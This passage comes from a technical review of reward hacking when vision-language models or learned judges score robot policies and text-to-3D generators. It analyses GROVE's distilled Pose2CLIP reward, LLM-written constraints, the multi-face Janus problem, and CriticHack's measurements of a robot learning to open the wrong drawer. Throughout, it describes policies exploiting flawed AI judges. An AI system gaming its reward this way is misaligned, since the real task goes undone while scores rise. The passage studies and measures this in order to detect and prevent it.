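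Suppose instead that each training example comes from a randomly chosen camera. Let $t_v(s)$ be the judge's score for state $s$ from camera $v$, $\bar t(s)$ the average over cameras, and $h(s)$ the small model's output. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[(h(s) - t_v(s))^2\big] = (h(s) - \bar t(s))^2 + \text{Var}_v\big(t_v(s)\big).$$

The last term does not depend on $h$, so training moves $h$ towards the average. A model trained on squared error therefore learns the mean over views even if nobody averages the targets first, and it has the weakness described earlier.

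Small networks also tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. This smooths out random noise in the judge's scores, but it can blur important distinctions. For example, the network may give similar scores to a hand touching a cup and a hand 1 cm away from it, unless its training data contain many examples near the point of contact.

### How Pose2CLIP learns from rendered poses

*GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pose2CLIP, a distilled model that replaces CLIP's image encoder for a simulated humanoid. Pose2CLIP takes 45 numbers, three angles for each of 15 joints, and estimates the feature that CLIP would produce from pictures of that pose.

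The team collected about 1.7 million poses, mostly from datasets of human movement. Blender, a graphics program, rendered each pose as a realistic person from five directions, in 45-degree steps from front to rear. The team encoded each picture with CLIP and averaged the five features. They then trained a network with two hidden layers to predict this average from the joint angles, using squared error as the loss. Training took eight hours on one graphics card.

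Common poses such as standing would dominate a random sample, so the team sorted the poses into 500 clusters. For each training example, they picked a random cluster and then a random pose within it. A pose in a cluster of 100 therefore appears 100 times as often as one in a cluster of 10,000.

A policy in training also produces poses that people rarely adopt. The program records some of these, renders them and adds them to the training set. They make up 36,272 of the 1.7 million frames, or about 2%.

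During policy training, the reward $R_V(s, I)$ for instruction $I$ is the CLIP score computed with Pose2CLIP's output instead of the image embedding. That output approximates an averaged feature, so the score includes the small bonus, derived earlier, for disagreement between views.

The front and side cameras are perpendicular, so one can show a depth error that the other misses. But averaging the scores dilutes an error that only one camera shows. If an error lowers the cosine from 0.30 to 0.20 in one image and is invisible in the other four, the mean falls only from 0.30 to 0.28.

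Pose2CLIP's inputs create a different ambiguity, because joint angles omit the body's height above the floor, its speed and the position of any object. A humanoid in mid-air gets the same score as one on the ground with the same joint angles, and the score cannot reflect whether a hand has reached a target. Cui and colleagues also released a version for a 24-joint body that adds the height of the pelvis. Neither version takes velocities as input, so holding a pose can earn a higher reward than moving, as it can when the judge scores still images.

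### Constraints written by a language model

GROVE combines this score with a second reward:

$$R_{\text{GROVE}}(s, a, I) = \omega_V R_V(s, I) + \omega_L R_L(s, a; I).$$

Here $a$ is the action, and $\omega_V$ and $\omega_L$ are weights. The language model o1-preview writes $R_L$ as a short program from the instruction and a description of the simulator and the body. The program can use exact positions and velocities, so it can supply information that Pose2CLIP lacks. Depth ambiguity doesn't affect the program, but the program can still reward the wrong behaviour.

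The paper's appendix prints an example for "boxing with two arms". Let $d_L$ and $d_R$ be the distances in metres from the left and right hands to the torso, and $d_H$ the distance between the hands. The reward is

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(e^{-d_L/0.2} + e^{-d_R/0.2} + e^{-d_H/0.2}\right).$$

With all three distances at 0.2 m, the humanoid earns 0.37 per step. If it extends one hand so that $d_L$ and $d_H$ grow to 0.6 m, it earns 0.16. Punching therefore cuts the reward by more than half, and the best strategy is to hold both hands against the torso. Gemini 1.5 Pro's version also encourages stillness, because it gives more reward for slower hands. GPT-4o's version rewards arm speed, but it refers to joints that the 15-joint body does not have.

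GROVE uses $R_V$ to catch bad constraints. The language model writes a new $R_L$ when the average of $R_V$ over all parallel environments has fallen for eight steps in a row and the latest average is below 0.1. This test can catch a constraint that pulls the humanoid steadily away from the instruction. It won't catch a constraint that holds the humanoid in a wrong pose with a constant $R_V$, or behaviour that fools Pose2CLIP, because such behaviour raises $R_V$.

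### Human ratings and CLIP scores

Cui and colleagues tested five instructions, including "conduct the orchestra" and "running while jumping hurdles". Thirty people rated the resulting movements from 0 to 10 for task completion and naturalness. The researchers also computed the CLIP similarity between rendered frames and the instruction. In the table, "VLM" means CLIP scores of the simulator's own pictures, and "constraints" means the language model's reward.

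| Version | Completion | Naturalness | CLIP similarity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM only (AnySkill) | 6.11 | 5.94 | 23.9 | 59 min |
| VLM and constraints | 6.95 | 6.29 | 24.1 | 47 min |
| Constraints only, never rewritten | 6.62 | 5.91 | 23.0 | 20 min |
| Constraints only, rewritten | 6.65 | 6.18 | 24.1 | 19 min |
| Pose2CLIP only | 6.79 | 5.95 | 24.5 | 16 min |
| Pose2CLIP and constraints, never rewritten | 7.27 | 6.74 | 25.3 | 7 min |
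| Full GROVE | 7.92 | 6.79 | 29.0 | 7 min |

AnySkill, an earlier method, trains a humanoid on CLIP scores alone. GROVE's completion rating of 7.92 is 30% higher than AnySkill's 6.11, and its naturalness rating is 14% higher. In the abstract published at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Cui and colleagues report gains of 25.7% and 22.2%, which do not match this comparison.

Replacing the VLM's scores with Pose2CLIP raised completion by 0.68 without constraints and by 0.97 with them. Without constraints, naturalness barely changed. The replacement also introduced more realistic images and averaging over five views, so distillation itself may explain little of the gain. The team did not test a Pose2CLIP trained on one view, which would have isolated the effect of the extra views.

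The completion and naturalness ratings are the better evidence, because the raters did not depend on CLIP. But they watched from standardised angles, so they could also miss faults not visible from those angles. The tables also don't show how much results varied between raters or training runs, and five instructions is a small sample.

CLIP similarity is weak evidence of success because the policy was trained on an imitation of CLIP. The similarity score should rise whether the humanoid performs the instruction or finds a pose that CLIP scores too highly. It also tracks human judgment loosely in the paper's comparison with other methods. AvatarCLIP, which generates movements with CLIP's guidance, scored higher on similarity than TMR, which retrieves recorded human movements (22.1 against 18.9), but lower on completion (1.6 against 3.8).

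CLIP's similarity scores for rendered frames rose to 29.0, the highest in the table, so the policy probably found poses that CLIP itself rates highly. If it had mainly exploited differences between Pose2CLIP and CLIP, its reward would have risen without a matching rise in those scores.

The claimed 8.4-fold speed-up compares the full system's 7 minutes with AnySkill's 59. Pose2CLIP alone reduced the time to 16 minutes, and the constraints account for the rest of the reduction. These times exclude the work of making Pose2CLIP. Training it took eight hours, which the system recovers after about nine new skills, at 52 minutes saved per skill. The team also had to render about 8.5 million pictures, which would take nearly ten days at ten pictures per second. Pose2CLIP therefore saves a designer a great deal of time over hundreds of skills, but none on a single skill for one body.

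Cui and colleagues also compared GROVE with Rocamonde and colleagues' method for teaching a humanoid to bow. GROVE took 47 minutes and got a completion rating of 6.3. The older method took 411 minutes and got 1.7, or 3.5 with improved textures. GROVE also used constraints from the language model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either.

### Errors the small model keeps and errors it adds

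To check Pose2CLIP against human judgment, the team asked 25 people to rate how well various poses matched various descriptions. If $M$ holds a method's scores and $M_{GT}$ the human ratings, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each description, the agreement is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum (M - M_{GT})^2}{\sum (M^2 + M_{GT}^2)}}.$$

CLIP scored 0.37 with the simulator's pictures and 0.49 with Blender's. Pose2CLIP, the distilled model, scored 0.48, so distillation kept nearly all the benefit of better pictures but did not correct CLIP's mistakes.

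The absolute level, 0.49, is harder to interpret because without a chance baseline it could mean anything from fairly good agreement to almost none. Two unrelated sets of scores, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, would get about 0.5 on this measure. The chance level is lower if most of the human ratings are near zero, which is likely when each description fits only a few poses.

On poses held back from training, the average cosine similarity between Pose2CLIP's features and CLIP's was 0.86. If the error pointed in a random direction in the 512-dimensional feature space used here, it would typically shift the score by about 0.02, as much as the fault visible from one camera in the example above. CLIP's features are also similar for pictures of the same figure in different poses, so even a model that ignored the pose might get a fairly high cosine similarity.

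Policy training favours poses that Pose2CLIP overrates, and Pose2CLIP's errors are likely to be largest for poses unlike anything in its training data. Adding the policy's own poses to that data helps because CLIP supplies correct targets for them, unless CLIP overrates them too.

GROVE's humanoid experiments are a mild test of this risk because the policy sends commands to CALM, a controller already trained on recorded human movement, which makes strange poses harder to reach. A policy that controlled every joint directly could find them more easily.

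I found no experiment that trains some policies against a judge and others against its distilled copy, using the same pictures and views, and then compares the policies' true success. The claim that distillation reduces reward hacking is therefore untested. *CriticHack*, which a later section covers, measures hacking directly, but only for reward models that score camera images.

### Rewards learned from a VLM's comparisons

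The reward network in Wang and colleagues' method is also a small model trained on a VLM's output, but it takes an image as input. It avoids most calls to the VLM, but the program must still render every state, and two states with identical images still get identical rewards. The method assumes that one or more images can show whether a state is good.

Wang and colleagues found that the learned reward was noisy and had many local minima along an expert's path, so a policy could get stuck where every small change lowered its reward. The reward still peaked where progress was greatest on two of the three tasks they plotted, but not on the third, sweeping a cube into a hole. They also warn that biases in the VLM may pass into the reward and then into the policy.

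The accuracy of the comparisons varies widely between VLMs. Chen and colleagues gave several models 100 comparisons on each of ten tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 70–91% of the time, depending on the task, while Gemma-3 12B never exceeded 54%. On opening a drawer, CLIP was right only 7% of the time, so it almost always preferred the worse picture. A small model that copied those labels would learn to reward a closed drawer. Consistent errors like this are worse than random guesses for any judge, including the newer models that have replaced these.

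A learned reward can also change during training as the network receives new pictures. When Chen and colleagues scored the same expert demonstration after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps, the values differed substantially. A model that compared consecutive pictures was more consistent, and adding it raised success on four Minecraft tasks from 29–53% to 52–95%. However, they tested the best saved version of each policy, so a policy that first learned the task and later began to exploit the reward would still look successful.

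*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains the reward model on the VLM's ratings of individual attempts instead of on comparisons. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences, which removes the small model's errors but leaves the VLM's.

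In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) drew the path of the robot's hand on the final picture shown to the VLM. For attempts that ended in nearly the same position, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's comparisons from 68% to 84%. The line is a flat projection, so movement towards or away from the camera remains hard to see.

They also report one of the few direct measurements of misalignment, which fell from 0.35 to 0.15 when they added a second term to the reward model's loss. But the comparisons in that test came from a program with access to the true reward, so the result says little about a VLM's errors. The term itself is

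$$L_{\text{agent}} = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is an episode produced by the current policy $\pi$, $r$ is the learned reward and $\lambda$ is a weight. Minimising this term *raises* the reward for whatever the policy currently does. If the VLM has already accepted a fake grasp, the formula would push its reward up further.

### Using the learned score as a potential

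*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how a VLM's errors affect training. Its robot-arm tasks had a correct but sparse reward, which was 1 for each step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. Müller and Kudenko trained a small model on a VLM's comparisons of pictures from one fixed camera and used it in two ways. The first added the model's score directly to the true reward at every step. They ran each version five times and measured success by the true reward alone.

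| Task | Accuracy of the VLM's comparisons | Effect of adding the score directly |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 75% | Helped |
| Turning on a burner | 70% | Interfered with learning |
| Flipping a light switch | 60% | Interfered with learning |
| Pressing a button | 59% | Interfered with learning |
| Opening a window | 55% | Helped |

Accuracy did not predict which tasks would suffer. One reason may be that Müller and Kudenko measured it on pictures from expert attempts, which contain no convincing failures. They attribute the interference to labelling errors that create wrong incentives. However, they do not describe what the affected policies did, so some may have learned badly instead of exploiting the score.

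The second way uses the score as a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how close a state is to the goal. The policy receives the change in potential instead of the potential itself:

$$r'(s, s') = r_{\text{true}}(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel in pairs:

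$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The method sets the potential of the final state to zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. That depends only on where the episode started, so it can't make one policy better than another.

Suppose a robot starts at a potential of 0.1 and moves into a fake grasp with a potential of 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, it gains 0.7 on the way and loses 0.8 when the episode ends, for a total of −0.1, the same as if it had never moved. If the score were used directly as the reward, holding the fake grasp for 100 steps would give a total reward of 80.

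The protection holds however ambiguous the camera view is, because the image is still a function of the state. In the experiments, learning was faster with this version than with the sparse reward alone on all five tasks in the table. This version also did slightly better on two other tasks, where the VLM's comparisons were no better than chance.

But the method can only protect a true reward that already exists, and neither the reaching project nor GROVE's humanoid instructions had one. If a VLM also decided whether the task was complete, the policy could exploit that decision as before.

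The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly training finds it. On a door-opening task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with labels of known accuracy and ran each setting 20 times. Learning sped up when at least 60% of the labels were correct. When most labels were wrong, the policy learned more slowly at first, but it learned to open the door even when every label was wrong.

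## Does the same problem arise when generating 3D objects?

A request such as "a corgi wearing a hat" has no correct reward for potential-based shaping to preserve. *Text-to-3D* systems turn such requests into 3D objects, and many learn from rendered pictures. In their best-known failure, the *Janus problem*, each picture looks right but the object is wrong. The problem is named after the Roman god with two faces. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023) describes the typical case, a person or animal with another face where the back of its head should be.

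### Why every side gets a face

A widely used method called *score distillation* builds one object at a time. The object is often a *neural radiance field* (NeRF), a network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. At every step, the program renders the object from some viewpoint and adds random noise to the picture. A text-to-image diffusion model, trained to turn noise into pictures that match a text, estimates how to remove the noise. The program then changes the object so that it looks more like the denoised picture from that viewpoint.

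Let $\theta$ be the numbers that define the object, $I(\theta, v)$ its picture from viewpoint $v$, and $x_t = I(\theta, v) + \sigma\epsilon$ the picture with noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$. The object changes in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}_{v,t,\epsilon}\left[w(t)\left(s(x_t, y, t) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)\frac{\partial I(\theta, v)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

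Here $s$ is the direction in which the diffusion model would move the noisy picture to make it more likely given the text $y$, and $-\epsilon/\sigma$ points back to the original rendering. Their difference is the change the model would make to the rendering. The last factor converts that change in pixels into a change in the object, and $w(t)$ is a weight for the noise level $t$.

In score distillation, a diffusion model judges the rendered images instead of a VLM. The formula averages over viewpoints, but each term involves only one image. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2024) traces the Janus problem to the fact that the method makes each view likely on its own. If the most likely picture of a corgi shows its face, the method pushes the object towards having a face on every side.

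Telling the model where the camera is should help, since a picture taken from behind should not show a face. DreamFusion, the system that introduced score distillation, added "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the prompt according to the camera's angle. This reduced the problem but did not remove it, according to the survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024). One reason is that image models often ignore these words. When asked for the back of a peacock, the model in *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* drew the front, which is more common in its training pictures.

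A VLM that scores each picture separately creates the same incentive. Suppose a judge gives these scores for "a corgi":

| Object | Front | Left | Right | Back | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal corgi | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Corgi with four faces | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The corgi with four faces has a higher mean score and a higher minimum score than the normal corgi. The difference is larger for the minimum, because the normal corgi's lowest score comes from a good picture of its back. Adding cameras doesn't change this, for the same reason that a robot scored on still images does best by holding its highest-scoring pose. In its evaluation, *DreamControl* (2023) computes CLIP scores without the multi-view pictures, because extra faces could raise the similarity.

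### Pictures that fit together and objects that make sense

To catch the extra faces, a reward has to compare the pictures with one another. Checking whether the pictures could all show the same object is different from checking whether that object is plausible. A corgi with four solid faces passes the first check, because photographs of it from every side would be consistent with one another.

In score distillation, all the pictures are rendered from one object, so they are always consistent with each other and only a plausibility check can catch the extra faces. Other systems first generate several views with an image model and then build an object from them. Those views may be inconsistent, meaning that no single object could produce them all.

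### Carve3D: rebuild the object and photograph it again

*Carve3D* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) aimed to reduce contradictions between the images generated by Instant3D, a diffusion model that draws four views of an object in a two-by-two grid. The views could be inconsistent about which way a shopping cart faced, for instance, and the 3D object built from them then had blurred or broken parts.

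Their reward takes four steps. The diffusion model draws the views $x_1, \dots, x_4$. A reconstruction network builds a NeRF from them in a single pass. The renderer draws that NeRF from the same four camera positions, which gives $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_4$. The program then compares each original with its counterpart using LPIPS, a *perceptual distance* based on the features that a neural network extracts from two pictures. In outline, the reward is

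$$R = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{v=1}^{4} \text{LPIPS}\big(\text{crop}_v(x_v),\ \text{crop}_v(\hat{x}_v)\big).$$

The NeRF can reproduce all four input views if they agree, but otherwise its pictures differ from them. To test this, the team took consistent views of an existing 3D object and altered part of one view. The distance between the NeRF's pictures and the input views rose steadily as the altered part grew.

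The cropping prevents a simple form of reward hacking, which is shrinking the object to lower the distance. If the distance is an average over the picture's area and the white background has no error, an object that fills half the picture with an average error of 0.2 gives a distance of 0.10. Halving the object's width and height leaves it covering an eighth of the picture, and the distance falls to 0.025 although the views agree no better than before. Xie and colleagues therefore find the smallest square around the object in each original view, crop both pictures to that square and enlarge them to a fixed size.

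This reward uses neither a VLM nor the text. A plain ball would score well for any instruction, because its views are easy to reproduce. Long training did cause this kind of damage, reducing variety, texture and agreement with the text. At one point in training, the object generated for "a pug wearing a bee costume" had lost the pug's body. The team added a penalty for moving away from the original model (a *KL penalty*) and stopped training once the model had moved a set distance, which they chose by looking at the results.

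On 414 test prompts, the average distance fell from 0.0892 to 0.0606. Ten times as much ordinary fine-tuning on 3D data lowered it only to 0.0685. Since the model trained on this distance, human judgments are better evidence. Fifteen people compared results for 20 prompts. The paper reports that 68.33% of participants favoured the new model's consistency, and that they were evenly split on which model's results matched the text better. No whole number of people out of 15 gives 68.33%, but 205 of 300 votes would.

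A corgi with four solid faces would score well on Carve3D's reward. Xie and colleagues say extra faces are reduced by an earlier step, in which a fine-tuned model generates all the views at once. The reward also checks the rebuilt object only from the four camera angles of those views, so it can miss faults visible from other angles.

A later paper, *Text-to-3D by Stitching a Multi-view Reconstruction Network to a Video Generator* (2025), combines the same comparison with two rewards that use the text: CLIP scores and scores from HPSv2.1, a model of human preferences between images. It applies both scores to the generated views and to renderings of the rebuilt object. A plain ball would then lose reward for not matching the instruction.

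### VLM3D: ask about all the views at once

*Vision-Language Models as Differentiable Semantic and Spatial Rewards for Text-to-3D Generation* (Bai, Li et al., 2025) uses a VLM to check whether the object is plausible. Its system, VLM3D, renders eight views of the object at each step and gives them to Qwen2.5-VL 7B in a single query, with a prompt explaining that they show one object. The VLM may answer only yes or no to whether the object both matches the text and is geometrically sound, with no "multiple faces on one part", broken surfaces or intersecting shapes.

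The reward is the log-odds of "yes". If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers, then

$$r_{\text{VLM}} = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}, \qquad L = L_{\text{SDS}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{VLM}},$$

where $L_{\text{SDS}}$ is the score-distillation loss and $\lambda$ is a weight. The reward is *differentiable*: the program can calculate how a small change in any pixel would affect the answer, and pass that back through the renderer to the object. Standard VLM software breaks this chain when it prepares images, so the team rewrote that part.

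Log-odds keep rising after the VLM is nearly certain. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as going from 50% to about 91%. Combined with exact gradients, this could push the object towards details that raise the VLM's confidence without improving the shape. VLM3D limits this pressure by lowering $\lambda$ from 300 to 1 over the first 10,000 steps and keeping it there for another 5,000. Bai and colleagues do not report testing for this.

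The paper's ablations test the number of views and the question about geometry separately. With eight views but no question about geometry, a cat still had several faces, and a bicycle had floating parts and fractured surfaces. With the question but only one view, extra faces also appeared. So in these examples the VLM needed both several views and an instruction to look for contradictions between them. However, the paper shows this only in a few pictures and gives no failure rates.

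VLM3D also followed some spatial instructions better than MVDream, the diffusion model it builds on. VLM3D put a green apple in or beside a plate as instructed, while MVDream put it in the plate both times. Given a long description of a statue of a kissing couple, VLM3D produced both figures but missed the nurse's raised leg and outstretched arms. A VLM could readily describe those details from a photograph of the statue, so a VLM's ability to recognise a detail did not guarantee that its reward would lead to that detail in the 3D object.

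On 110 benchmark prompts, VLM3D received a plausibility rating of 1,294, against 1,148 for MVDream. Under the usual Elo formula, VLM3D would win about 70% of direct comparisons. The ratings come from comparisons made by GPT-4o-mini rather than people. Since one VLM trained the system and another evaluated it, both may miss the same faults.

Counting extra faces would give more direct evidence, but it is laborious. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) relied on inspecting videos by hand because its team found no good automatic detector. *RecDreamer* (2025) gives one point for each extra face or body and half a point for each extra limb or tail, so a bust with three faces gets 2 points. Neither GPT-4o-mini's ratings nor the VLM3D ablations provide such a count.

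### Reward hacking with six views

*OuroReward* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of reward hacking in this field. The researchers, a different group from the GROVE team, used reinforcement learning to train existing text-to-3D models, rendering six views of each object during training. Their rewards included HyperScore, a model that rates the quality of 3D objects from rendered views. Their algorithms included GRPO, which generates several objects for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the effect on Hunyuan3D-2.1, measured on 1,000 test prompts.

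| Measure | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HyperScore (the reward) | 3.625 | 3.912 |
| Rank2Score | 4.151 | 4.120 |
| CLIP score | 0.232 | 0.218 |
| ImageReward | 0.519 | 0.498 |
| Uni3D | 0.265 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3-VL | 6.897 | 6.590 |

The reward rose and all five other measures fell. One of the five, Uni3D, is computed from the 3D shape rather than from images, so the choice of cameras does not explain its fall. None of the five is a ground-truth measure, and the paper does not report how much the results vary between training runs. On a second model, TRELLIS, the same procedure raised HyperScore by a similar amount and left the other measures almost unchanged.

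Cui, Zhang and colleagues reduced the divergence without changing the cameras. They chose prompts suited to the model's current ability and optimised text alignment, geometry, texture and overall quality mainly in sequence rather than averaging them. With GRPO, HyperScore rose to 4.316 on Hunyuan3D-2.1, and the other measures also ended above their starting values. When the team averaged the four qualities instead, some objects had duplicated ears or missing parts, even though training used six views.

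People preferred the new method by a wide margin. For each of 300 prompts, ten participants ranked the results of four training methods. With HyperScore as the reward on Hunyuan3D-2.1, the two versions with the team's changes won 37.3% and 56.3% of the time, while plain GRPO won 1.3%. The table of win rates leaves out the untrained model, so we can't tell from these rankings whether people thought GRPO had made the objects worse.

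Another of the team's experiments tests whether a judge with direct access to the shape would be safer. They trained TRELLIS, with their full method, on different rewards:

| Reward used in training | Uni3D | Qwen3-VL | HyperScore | Rank2Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.254 | 6.483 | 3.466 | 3.713 |
| Uni3D | 0.540 | 6.501 | 3.578 | 3.732 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.263 | 7.851 | 3.637 | 3.870 |

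Training on Uni3D's score more than doubled that score but barely changed those from Qwen3-VL and Rank2Score. Uni3D scores the whole shape, which avoids the ambiguity of a picture, but a policy can still raise its score without a matching gain on the other scorers. Training on Qwen3-VL's score transferred somewhat better, though that score also rose far more than the other two.

Even a reward based on a known correct answer can leave something out. In *Direct Reward Fine-Tuning on Poses for Single Image to 3D Human*, Do, Huh and colleagues (2026) based the reward on how closely the skeleton visible in six generated views matched the person's true pose. The reward kept rising while image quality got worse, because the reward didn't measure it. Like Xie and colleagues, they added a KL penalty.

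Tang, Guo and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about general VLMs as judges. In *Are We Ready for RL in Text-to-3D Generation?*, they found that these models give a robust signal for 3D attributes, and that it is crucial for rewards to agree with human preferences. Their system optimises the overall shape before the texture, with a separate set of rewards for each. That order makes sense for the Janus problem, because an extra head is an error in shape, which better texture can't fix and may make more convincing.

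### What the optimiser controls, and what the designer controls

A second camera can be less useful for catching errors in a 3D object than it was for the robot arm. In the reaching project, both cameras showed the same gripper, so the side view revealed an error that the front view hid. A text-to-3D optimiser shapes the whole object, and cameras in front of and behind a corgi show almost entirely different surfaces. The optimiser can therefore put a face on each side without making either image look wrong.

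The designer has more freedom with the cameras when generating 3D objects than when training robots. A robot's arm can block a view, and a moving scene needs pictures from the same instant. A generated object stands still with nothing around it, so the program can render it from above, from below or from new random angles at every step, as VLM3D does. A fault that is visible from outside will probably show up in some render. This makes depth ambiguity much easier to remove, although outside cameras still cannot show the inside of a closed object.

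## Which faults remain when the view is clear?

Cameras around a generated object can reveal almost any fault on its surface, but the judge still has to score that fault correctly. The same applies when a judge scores videos of robots. *RoboReward* tested this with a benchmark of 2,831 examples, each pairing a real-robot video and an instruction with a grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A person checked every example and discarded those whose video did not justify the grade, so the evidence was generally visible.

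### Judges' accuracy on videos of real robots

Twenty-two models graded the videos. RoboReward-8B, the paper's own model, was wrong by 0.67 grades on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. Always answering 3 would be wrong by 1.2 grades on average if all five grades were equally common. The test may favor GPT-5 mini, because the team used it to filter the automatically generated examples and showed its reasoning to the people who checked them.

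Accuracy also varied widely between sets of recordings. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.40 on a set about picking up and stacking objects, but 1.49 on one about pushing and turning them. The tests by Dan and by Liang, Lin and colleagues show that the successors to these general models still make mistakes when the view is clear.

Some of the errors are false positives. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that had left a drawer closed and to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy was supposed to go. A robot that did open the drawer received only 2 out of 5.

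*RoboReward* then used different rewards to train a real robot arm and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving the monkey onto the towel | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate judge produced the better policy. In three simulated tasks, a judge's accuracy on held-out recordings also correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy trained with that judge. The paper concludes that accuracy on fixed recordings is an effective guide to how useful a judge will be in training. But a success rate doesn't show what the robot does when it fails.

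In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of the same name on more than a million videos, mostly of robots, to estimate progress, detect success and pick the better of two attempts. Some training pairs showed two different tasks, and the judge had to give zero progress to the video that did not match the instruction. On new recordings, it picked the matching video 97.6% of the time, but when both videos showed the same task and differed in quality, it picked the better one only 82.5% of the time.

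The team also trained a real robot to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer, but only to 55% with RoboReward-4B, a smaller version of RoboReward-8B. RoboReward-4B often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

The figure of 97.6% does not show that Robometer solved this problem, because a judge can often tell videos of two different tasks apart by the action alone. A stricter test keeps the action the same and changes only the object.

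### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues ran this stricter test in *CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further and failed to open the middle one. The simulator's record of the drawers' positions determined the outcome.

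The policy first learned from demonstrations. The team then fine-tuned it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 5,040 attempts per training run. After each attempt, Robometer received the instruction and eight frames from one camera, and its estimated probability of success became the reward. In control runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

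Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

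The 95% intervals extend roughly 3 to 5 points on either side of each figure, so the last change in wrong-object failures could easily be zero. The effect of the judge is much clearer. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by between −0.4 and +4.1 points in the five control runs. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

Robometer's published recipe adds a reward for progress at every step and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of the successes.

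Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but in about half of the additional successes the robot also pulled out the upper drawer. Successes in which the robot left the upper drawer more or less alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 with the simulator's measure.

The effect was smaller when training started from another policy, which used a different drawer layout and had already trained on both judges. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. A version of the simulator's measure that rewarded progress at every step raised success by 13.3 and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. In the five Robometer runs, of the attempts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

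Luo and colleagues also tested the policies from the main experiment on a physical robot arm, without further training. They ran 120 trials for each row below.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The trials are therefore good evidence that the problem carries over to a real robot, but they give only a rough estimate of its size.

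### Why the usual checks pass

Robometer passed the two checks a designer would probably run before trusting a judge. It scored successes above failures, and the policy's success rate rose during training.

AUROC is a common measure of how well a judge separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect judge gets 1 and guessing gives 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 when all failures were included, but only 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-object ones.

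The overall figure hides this weakness because wrong-object failures were a minority. Let $\lambda$ be their share of all failures. Then

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}},$$

where each $A$ is the AUROC of successes against that group of failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, so $\lambda$ is about 0.17. In most of the other 352, the robot made little progress, and $A_{\text{other}}$ was .914. The sum is $0.17 \times .539 + 0.83 \times .914 \approx .850$.

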